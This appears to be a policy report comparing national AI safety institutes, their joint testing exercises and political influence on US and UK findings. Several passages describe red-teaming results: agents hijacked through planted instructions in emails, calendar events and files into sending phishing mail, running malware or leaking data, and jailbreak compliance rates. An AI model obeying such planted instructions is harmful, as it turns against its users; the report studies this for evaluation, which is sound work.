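The grants, which fund research outside the institute, are the more visible stream. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reported ten one-year awards of C$100,000 each. Eight projects in the social sciences and humanities followed in March 2026. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, puts the whole grant programme at C$27m, which would be more than half of the institute's initial C$50m.

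The NRC stream had 13 projects by the time of the official note, including ones on deepfake detection, safe robots, autonomous agents and new benchmarks. The government chooses the subjects and its own scientists take part, although they work for the NRC rather than the institute's office. The note gives no results from the projects, so it isn't possible to judge them.

Canada's most distinctive subject is synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video generated by AI. The Canadian institute and Australia jointly lead the International Network's research on it and published a research agenda in July 2025. Both Canadian streams also include work on the subject. The NRC works on detecting deepfakes, and a CIFAR project is studying what happens when synthetic material enters the justice system.

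The Canadian AI Safety Institute published its first blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, in July 2026, more than a year and a half after the institute's launch. The post recommends that almost every evaluation report a confidence interval, and it treats overlapping intervals as a warning that the higher-scoring model may not be better. That is reasonable, but when both models answer the same questions, evaluators can often learn more by comparing the models question by question.

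In the post, the institute also argues that evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of their test questions, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones and train on those. Many evaluators withhold only a few, to check whether a model has memorised the published ones. The institute also asks evaluators to declare their relationships with developers. That would apply to the institute itself if it published a test of Cohere, the Canadian developer with which it has a memorandum of understanding.

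The institute's mandate included testing models from the start, but The Logic reported when the institute launched that the government had not decided whether to seek access to them before release. The institute has since published little technical work under its own name. The post gives useful advice based largely on known statistical methods and reports no new finding.

### France

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) is a federation. LNE (2025) reports that the government inaugurated it on 31 January 2025 with four members:

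- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national institute for computer science
- LNE, the national testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation

The economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security steer INESIA, the French institute. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) explains that the government created no new legal entity. INESIA could therefore start with experienced people. LNE alone had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years, including systems for language, images and robots.

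INESIA is also unusually closely tied to binding rules, because part of its job is to help regulators apply the EU's AI Act. Its methods are meant to cover all systems subject to the Act's requirements on matters such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency, including products much simpler than frontier models, many of them narrow systems. Tests for this purpose must help show whether a product meets a legal requirement, while UK AISI more often tests what the most capable models could do.

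The rest of INESIA's work programme consists of research led by Inria and comparisons of how well systems perform, with new benchmarks where existing ones fall short. For instance, Inria planned a public ranking of models in French, prepared with LNE and others, that would include questions from datasets based on the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam. The defence secretariat coordinated INESIA's first work roadmap, along with other national plans, according to a hearing record from the Assemblée nationale.

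INESIA's members publish under their own names, so it is often hard to tell which results belong to INESIA. For example, ANSSI (2025) reported on a cyber crisis exercise involving AI systems that it had organised around the Paris AI summit. ANSSI belongs to INESIA and the exercise addressed INESIA's subject, but ANSSI could have run it without the federation. INESIA's own publications include a post advising evaluators with limited resources to identify the decision a test will inform, then start with a test that needs few resources and continue only if it finds something.

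### How an institute's form affects its work

| Country | Form | Main technical output | Distinctive question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Institute staffed partly from an IT agency | Evaluation and red-teaming guides, AI-IRS | What should a company do when its AI system goes wrong? |
| Singapore | Government agency and university centre | Multilingual red-teaming, tests of applications and agents | Do protections work in every language and in the finished product? |
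| Korea | Institute within a public laboratory | Data-leakage tests with Singapore | Can agents be trusted with confidential data in ordinary work? |
| Canada | Government office, with grants and a public laboratory | Reporting advice, research agenda on synthetic content | How can people detect AI-generated content and limit its harm? |
| France | Federation of four public bodies | Members' evaluations and French-language benchmarks | Do AI systems meet legal requirements? |

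Institutes with technical staff and a host laboratory can run experiments. Singapore and Korea could each build testing software and compare the results, whereas Canada's policy office has to work through the NRC or outside researchers. A grant programme covers more subjects, from courtroom evidence to dialects, but the researchers control the schedule and publish the results. Grants are therefore better for building up a research field than for answering a minister's questions quickly.

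Of the five, Japan's institute is the closest to a standards body. Companies can easily adopt its guides, but writing them doesn't require the institute to discover anything new. A federation such as France's INESIA gains expertise quickly but risks having no clear output of its own.

Legal form only partly explains how much these institutes produce. Canada's institute can use the NRC, a large laboratory, but has published little from it. Korea's has the resources of ETRI nearby but only one detailed experiment in its own name. Both institutes were about two years old in late 2026, and their funding, staff and willingness to publish probably matter as much as where they sit in government.

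### Do small institutes duplicate larger ones?

Some of their work overlaps with that of UK AISI and NIST, especially the guidance. Canada's institute acknowledges in its post that NIST's AI 800-2 and the International Network's guidance already cover best practice for reporting, though the post applies the principles to more kinds of evaluation. Japan published its red-teaming guide after NIST's first draft of AI 800-1, and the guide lists that draft as a reference. A company whose staff read English could get much of this advice elsewhere, but a guide in Japanese with a worked example is more useful to a Japanese company.

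Tests in other languages are harder to dismiss as duplication. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that human reviewers in one of the Network's joint exercises found errors in automatic scoring for languages such as Telugu and Farsi. Canada had contributed speakers or materials in both languages to the Network's multilingual work. UK AISI also does some multilingual testing, but an institute without fluent reviewers could easily accept a wrong score.

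Translated safety tests can miss local dangers. Kim (2026), in *KT Unveils AI Safety Benchmark Reflecting Korean Culture*, describes a test that covers fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean system in which tenants pay a large deposit instead of monthly rent. A translated American test would be unlikely to include this. The telecoms company KT and Korea University built the test, so a country can examine AI in its own language without a government institute. An institute's advantage is that it can compare results with its counterparts abroad and has no product to sell.

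The data-leakage study also shows that repeating a test can be worthwhile. One institute could have written both sets of tasks and both sets of software, but separate teams are less likely to make the same assumptions.

None of this work required access to unreleased models. Baek and colleagues used models available through APIs, and Singapore's red-teaming challenges tested applications. Small institutes can therefore continue most of their distinctive research even if developers share unreleased models only with the US government.

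## Joint testing between countries

Institutes in different countries cooperate on testing in three ways. Two institutes can test one model together to learn what it can do. Several can run the same test to learn how much the result depends on translation, settings or graders. They can also agree on how evaluators should test, and these agreements ought to draw on experience from actual testing.

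### Britain and America test one model

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share research, model access and staff. UK AISI lists two joint pre-release tests from later that year, both of models that are now long out of date. The institutes published their evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

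Their next published joint test, of Kimi K3, came 19 months later. Neither UK AISI's list of posts nor NIST's list of CAISI news includes one in between. The institutes may have run others privately, since CAISI has published few of its results on American models, but there is no public evidence of this.

In 2024 the institutes had tested unreleased American models with the developers' consent. Kimi K3, by contrast, was a Chinese model that was already available. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of it a week after its release and four days before the deadline Moonshot AI had set for publishing the weights.

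Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of browser attacks. The benchmark measures progress in stages, from triggering a flaw to running any code the attacker chooses, which is the most severe outcome. Kimi K3 did not reach that last stage in any of the 41 tasks, an important weakness given that the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, it completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 was therefore better at hacking than the previous best open-weight model but well behind the frontier.

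The assessment combined UK AISI's simulated network with CAISI's capability scale, so each institute benefited from the other's work, but it wasn't a replication. The institutes published one set of results without saying who ran which test, so readers can't compare a British measurement with an American one. A second measurement would have been useful because Kimi K3's position on the scale depends on ExploitBench alone. AISI planned to run its own hacking tasks on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, but by late October it had listed no post about the results.

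### The International Network's exercises

The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

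The Network ran a pilot exercise in November 2024, a second in February 2025 and a third in July 2025. The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to assess particular models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cites a lesson from the earlier exercises, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

| | Languages, February 2025 | Leaks and fraud, July 2025 | Cyber-attacks, July 2025 |
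|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore, Japan and the UK | Singapore | The UK |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight | Two unnamed open-weight models |
| Languages compared | Ten | Nine | None |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 puzzles, usually with ten attempts at each |

The February exercise also had a cyber part, with over 130,000 prompts and 40 agent tasks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants in February, and the July report lists the same nine, which are all the members except the United States. Still, the July cyber tests used a version of the Cybench puzzles from CAISI, the US institute.

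### Translation

In the February exercise, Singapore's institute asked the two models for help with things like violent crime, plagiarism and invading someone's privacy. People fluent in each language judged whether the answers were acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports average acceptance rates of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, without identifying which was which. Results in other languages were within about 10–15% of those in English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, though, English was about 8% behind the best other language for one model and 14% behind for the other.

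A translated prompt can also stop testing what its authors intended. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test respect for copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping with the request would not have broken Canadian law.

Agents are harder to test across languages because translators also have to decide which parts of the tools' code to translate. If they change a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool may fail. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July exercise, in which some tasks were harmful requests and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send out private data. Averaged across languages, Model A passed about 46% of tasks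 and Model B about 23%.

These figures combine unsafe behavior with incompetence. On some harmless tasks, an agent failed if it leaked information, refused the task or couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in execution failures.

An agent can look safe because it is incompetent. On tasks involving sensitive information, Model B did 8% better in Farsi than in English. Canada's reviewers found that the agents were worse in Farsi at using the tools they needed to carry out unsafe instructions, not more cautious. The reviewers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

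### Graders and settings

In February, the model that graded answers disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The most common reason was that the grader accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. If all the Japanese disagreements had gone in the same direction, the error would have been larger than the gap between English and any other language.

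Graders and people disagreed more often about agents, though the two exercises used different models and tasks. The two graders in July differed from people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. They were usually too lenient, but both were stricter than people in Mandarin. In one case, a grader recorded an outright refusal despite also recording that the agent had started a harmful task. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

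For the cyber tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran a common baseline, then each changed different settings. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. Agents that lost their Python tool ran Python from the command line instead. On one benchmark, this took 13 times as many tokens for one model and 120 times as many for the other.

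Temperature controls how random a model's output is. On the InterCode hacking puzzles, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 made Model E try more than twice as many different actions but lowered its average score by 39%. Results for the other model, Model F, barely changed, possibly because other settings already limited its randomness.

The summary of the report on this nine-participant exercise reverses this finding and names Model F as the model that got worse. UK AISI's post repeats the mistake, even though the detailed analyses point to Model E.

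Reading transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. On InterCode, a keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail.

### Agreed practices and open questions

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement from its San Diego meeting. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should:

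- decide what a test is for before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- choose settings that suit the aim, whether that is a model's best performance or its typical performance
- check results for faults, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give the uncertainty in their results and design tests that resemble real use
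- consider different languages and cultures

Few evaluators would object to any of these. The five questions the members left open are harder:

- Should evaluations start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators prioritise when money and time are short?
- Which details should they publish, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should templates for reports be?
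- How should they test a complete AI system instead of a model alone?

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute reports that by then individual institutes had written papers on three of the questions: France's on priorities, Canada's on what to publish, and Singapore's on complete systems. Each paper gives the view of one institute, not a joint position. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* ends with further research questions.

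The Network (now NAAIMES) also completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), in July. *Best Practice* is much more specific than the February list. It says that evaluators comparing models should score them all the same way, but may use different prompts if they want each model's best performance. They should keep the grader's logs as well as the model's, and record which company hosted the model, because the same model can perform worse on one host than on another.

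The guidance's most demanding advice is about elicitation. An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score rises may end up with one that works only on those questions, so the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final score. On a 100-question test, that might leave 25 for the final score. If a model scores 60% and always answers each question the same way, the standard error in estimating its score on similar questions would be about 10 percentage points, compared with 5 if all 100 were used. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with short tests have good reason not to follow them strictly.

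The guidance covers only automated tests that put existing questions to models. It leaves out agents, safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and trials with people, which together make up most of UK AISI's recent published research. It also gives no instructions for translating a test, although both 2025 exercises had trouble with translation. Members plan to work on agents next.

### What joint testing adds

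Joint testing has rarely provided independent replication, though it could. In February 2025, Japan and Australia reran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different computing set-ups, but the main published rates came from a single run by Singapore. The later data-leakage study by Singapore and Korea is a better example of replication, because readers can compare the two institutes' results.

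Sharing resources is a clearer benefit. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued that institutes could pool expertise, datasets and infrastructure, and they did this in the language tests. Singapore's institute alone would have struggled to find fluent reviewers for Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

Joint work also sends a diplomatic signal. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the February agreement reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. The July guidance builds most notably on NIST's AI 800-2 and also cites UK AISI's research. The agreements may therefore do more to spread methods that Britain and America already used than to apply what the joint exercises found.

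The exercises changed how the participants test. Between February and July 2025, they added a second grading model and kept the grading models' verdicts off the sheets that human reviewers filled in. They also began recording invented content and inconsistent reasoning separately from safety. Singapore and Korea's later study went further by scoring competence and safety separately. Two of its Korean researchers, Baek and Noh, had worked on the July exercise, so the idea may well have come from that exercise.

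No joint exercise appears to have overturned a result an institute had already published. The exercises were unlikely to do so, since they mostly didn't disclose which model got which result and weren't designed to check earlier assessments.

In July 2025, participants in the Network's joint tests found that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes in the hacking tests, though they warned that more capable models might differ. In March 2026, UK AISI tested much larger limits and found that newer models do succeed more often with more tokens.

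## How political priorities change the research

Politicians and their officials can influence an institute's research in three ways. They can choose the questions, for example by telling staff to test Chinese models. They can shape how results reach the public by deciding which ones to publish or by adding a statement that claims more than the evidence supports. Or they can have someone change the results, so that the published score differs from the one staff measured.

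Each kind of influence requires different evidence. A written instruction can show that a politician chose a question, although staff might have studied it anyway. Readers can sometimes detect slanted presentation by comparing an assessment's summary with its tables. Altered results are the hardest to detect, and the best evidence would be the original test logs, testimony from someone who saw the change, or a failed attempt to reproduce the score.

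The three are also not equally wrong. Elected ministers have the right to decide which research to fund with public money, but a slanted summary misleads people, and a false score makes the research worthless.

### Britain's change of name

Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

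The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's subjects was how to stop people from using AI to make sexual images of children. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to outlaw owning AI tools optimised to make such images, so the research would support another department's policy.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the new name better matched the priorities staff had "always focussed on". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the government had previously committed to tackling a range of harms through the institute and now risked leaving them unaddressed. Both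 could be right if the institute had promised to study bias but done little work on it, in which case the renaming ended a commitment more than a research programme.

Kyle said his department would deal with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination. These efforts may produce useful remedies. But they move work on bias away from the staff who test models before release, so the government is less likely to find a biased model before it launches.

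Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at AI Now, a research institute that studies AI's effects on society, focused instead on UK AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. She welcomed the prospect of research into the weaknesses of AI systems that armed forces might use, but warned that superficial tests could clear those systems too early. She also wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships". When the government announced the institute's new name, it also announced a partnership in which Anthropic would work with a different government unit on using AI in public services and scientific research. There is no evidence that this gave Anthropic any say over UK AISI's tests, but ministers now hoped that a company whose models UK AISI evaluates would contribute to economic growth.

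The clearest political instruction came ten days after the renaming, when Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that he had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role" in testing models from any country, open or closed. He had told Parliament that American companies took security risks seriously, so he presumably wanted more attention to models from elsewhere. DeepSeek had released its R1 model a few weeks earlier, though Kyle didn't name the company.

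UK AISI has since tested several Chinese models, as Kyle wanted. It might have done so without the instruction, because measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones requires testing the best open-weight models, and Chinese companies made many of them.

### What changed in the British research

Counting UK AISI's posts on each subject before and after the renaming may not show the renaming's effect, because the counts could have changed for other reasons. In 2026, for example, the institute published far more about hacking than about chemistry and biology, although ministers had named both as priorities. It could have published the same mix under its old name.

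The subjects that the institute kept after it was renamed are more informative. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by a technology trade association, describes the agenda that UK AISI published that May. The agenda included AI's potential to manipulate opinions and disrupt society, and alignment research. The institute later published persuasion experiments, a survey about AI companionship and a test of whether chatbots disclose that they are AI. None of these is a conventional security subject, but "security" evidently covered much of what the staff wanted to study, especially since Kyle had said the institute would protect "democratic values".

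Crime is prominent among the priorities techUK describes, and bias is absent. UK AISI staff and government partners wrote a test of whether models help people embezzle money, which is the kind of work the criminal misuse team was set up to do. Ministers therefore seem to have influenced which subjects the institute added and avoided, without displacing most of its existing research.

### The American renamings and instructions

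In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Still, some observers expected little change. FedScoop reported that the centre's main role appeared to be about the same. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission" in a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

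The centre would keep testing models for dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, but Lutnick also gave it work that served American competition with China. It was to compare American models with those of "adversaries", track the adoption of foreign AI and look for foreign influence in foreign models. It was also to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure "US dominance" of international AI standards. By March 2026, NIST listed supporting the adoption of American AI, at home and abroad, among the centre's focus areas. That gives the centre a conflict of interest when it compares American models with Chinese ones.

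President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directed the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points", and to publish the results "as appropriate". The government can reasonably want to know whether a Chinese chatbot repeats propaganda. The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. Of all the instructions, this one is the hardest to justify scientifically, because misinformation is a risk whether or not an administration likes the word. NIST was still planning a revised framework in March 2026.

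The second renaming came from Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal agencies' official communications. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the order did not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, and that the Pentagon renamed its AI office too.

NIST's current list of tasks for CAISSI matches the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The order therefore doesn't seem to have changed what the centre studies, but the new term may mislead readers. The US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* presents it as a better description of the technology's promise and rapid progress, but a report that calls an ordinary chatbot "super intelligence" exaggerates what the staff tested, even if every number in it is correct.

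### Who runs the American centre

The centre had two directors and then an acting director within a few months in 2026. In April the White House removed one of the directors, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns had no time to publish anything as director, so the White House can't have been punishing him for a finding. His removal may discourage other good candidates, since many people with the necessary expertise have worked for an AI company that a president might come to dislike.

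Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned about three months later. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express (2026). Arvind Raman, who already ran the part of the department that oversees the centre, became acting director. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

Officials also moved control of the centre closer to the White House. On 12 October, CNA relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to transfer three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems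 with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cited two former officials who said the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. AP did not report that anyone had moved, and it still described the centre as part of the Commerce Department. An informal arrangement can be harder to scrutinise than a transfer, because outsiders can't easily find out who gives the orders.

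Some critics told AP they feared the White House would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the new arrangement might bring the centre more prominence and money. There is evidence that some findings have been muted, but no public evidence that any have been altered.

### What the American centre may publish

In June 2026, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out Trump's new order on testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The same people said the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Testing continued inside the government. Some officials said Cairncross and his allies wanted more control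 over evaluations.

CAISI continued to publish some work after the halt began. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, before officials had finished the framework required by the order, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out later that month. NIST also lists the autumn guidance on incidents and a post on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. AP's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too strong. Officials may have lifted the halt early or made an exception for Chinese models.

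The centre's published assessments of individual developers' models have shifted from American models to Chinese ones. Before June 2025, it published two, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then it has published six, on two sets of DeepSeek models, two Kimi models and two GLM models, with American models included only for comparison. NIST doesn't publish this tally, which comes from sorting the assessments by the model tested.

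The change is too large to be chance, but politics is only one possible cause. CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer, and the strongest open-weight models have often been Chinese. CAISI also continued to test American models in private, so the tally doesn't reliably show how staff spend their time.

The administration has also resisted requests for information about how it tests models. In August five Democratic senators asked it for an unclassified explanation of how it limits access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite a September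 agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

### DeepSeek and the commerce secretary

CAISI's assessments of Chinese models are the best place to look for political influence on findings, because the administration ordered the work and had a clear interest in the outcome. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the first of these, appeared on 30 September 2025. It compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

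The differences in security were much larger, even though CAISI compared American frontier models with R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model. In CAISI's hijacking tests, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents running on the American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in the simulation. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

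Lutnick said in a statement accompanying the results that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that the report showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models, so its results can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. Its staff wrote more cautiously that the models' shortcomings "may pose a risk".

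"Dominates" is also too strong for some of the capability results. In a table CAISI published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 trailed GPT-5 on all eight benchmarks but scored higher than Opus 4 on three, one in science and two in mathematics. The results support a claim that the best American model was ahead overall, but not that every leading American model beat DeepSeek on every benchmark.

In its summary, NIST says that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones, but it cites only one American model, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Other American models may have cost more than DeepSeek's.

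### Testing models for political narratives

CAISI also measured how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's views. It asked each model a set of questions and calculated the average percentage of party talking points that the model's answers supported. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. This ratio doesn't show how common the problem is, since it could mean 4% instead of 1%, or 80% instead of 20%.

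In its December assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI called it highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in the other languages. A company that uses the model only in English therefore has much less to worry about than one with Chinese-speaking customers. These rates aren't comparable with the September results because CAISI had added questions.

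The score is an imperfect measure of censorship. A censored model may refuse to discuss a banned subject instead of repeating the official view, and a model can repeat that view because it was common in the training data. The choice of narratives also made American models likely to do better, because their developers have little reason to train them to repeat Chinese party views. It would be fairer to test whether models repeat their own government's claims, but the Action Plan covered only the Chinese government's claims.

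Politicians influenced the results of this research by choosing a question on which Chinese models were likely to look worse. They didn't alter any data, and the answer can still be accurate and useful to someone choosing a chatbot.

### The later assessments

If the administration wanted every assessment to make Chinese models look bad, it did not get its way. CAISI has published favourable findings alongside unfavourable ones:

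| Published | Model | Finding unfavourable to the Chinese model | Finding favourable to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering | Highest score of seven models on a mathematics test |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did | Never hijacked by publicly available attacks |

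The Kimi K2 Thinking assessment contains a small sign of slanted or careless writing. CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in hacking and mathematics. But its table shows that the model improved most in those two domains, by 14 percentage points on one hacking test and about 7 on each mathematics test, compared with less than 5 on every software engineering or science test. The other hacking test showed no improvement. Someone may have garbled the sentence, and CAISI did publish the table that contradicts it.

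CAISI reached opposite conclusions about cost in its two DeepSeek assessments. In May 2026, it reported that V4 Pro cost less than other models of similar capability, but it had again compared DeepSeek's model with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. CAISI generalised too far in both assessments, first against DeepSeek and then in its favour, so the error looks more like a habit than a political slant.

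The assessments have also become less political. The May and July 2026 publications contain no statement from Lutnick and no test of party narratives. They mainly cover what the models can do, how easily attackers can misuse them and how they compare with American models.

GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is the most useful finding for judging whether officials altered results, because it went against the pattern that Lutnick had emphasised. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model, selected the most effective for each kind of task, and then tested it on new examples. The attacks arrived through emails, calendar events and documents, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. The model also withstood more of CAISI's automated adaptive attacks than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American ones. That part of the test covered only one malicious task, so CAISI concluded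 only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

GLM-5.2's other safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building attacks on browser software. CAISI reported both results, although either one alone could have supported a simpler conclusion.

### Are the comparisons fair?

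CAISI took several steps to test the Chinese models fairly. It ran GLM-5.2 with the settings Z.ai recommends and used the compressed version that Z.ai apparently serves to its customers. It also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check its setup.

The safeguard comparison is less even. CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' outer filters on, as the public uses them. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service. CAISI acknowledges that tests of that service could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The comparison is therefore fair for a business deciding whether to download GLM-5.2, but it may understate the safety of Z.ai's own product.

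This also makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the developer's country or from the decision to publish the weights. A better comparison would test Chinese open-weight models and American ones such as gpt-oss under the same conditions, and report each model's results separately. NIST's September 2025 summary gave a single 8% figure for the American models' compliance with malicious requests, so readers couldn't tell how gpt-oss had done.

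### Did anyone alter the results?

There is no public evidence that anyone falsified results. The favourable findings make a general policy of falsification unlikely, but they can't rule out a change to a single number. CAISI chose its test suite for V4 Pro in advance, but that would not have stopped someone from editing a score later.

Independent tests are stronger evidence. UK AISI measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability with its own private tasks and found the model comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, as CAISI did. A falsified CAISI result would probably not have agreed so well with UK AISI's. Outsiders can also download the Chinese models and run the public benchmarks themselves, so anyone who altered those scores would risk being caught.

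The security results are harder to check because CAISI's hijacking test and its tests of hacking and biology safeguards are private. Officials have relied most on security findings when warning people against Chinese AI. CAISI could make the results easier to trust by letting an outside evaluator rerun a sample of the tests under a confidentiality agreement.

A record of changes would help too. CAISI's full GLM-5.2 assessment has an official completion date of 8 July, but it gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, the day of its release, so someone edited it after completion. That edit is harmless, but readers can't tell what else changed in those nine days.

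### The case for independence from ministers

The argument for making the institutes independent has four premises:

1. The public needs findings that it can trust.
2. Ministers have an interest in what the findings are.
3. Ministers who control an institute's leadership and publications can act on that interest.
4. Outsiders often can't tell when ministers have done so.

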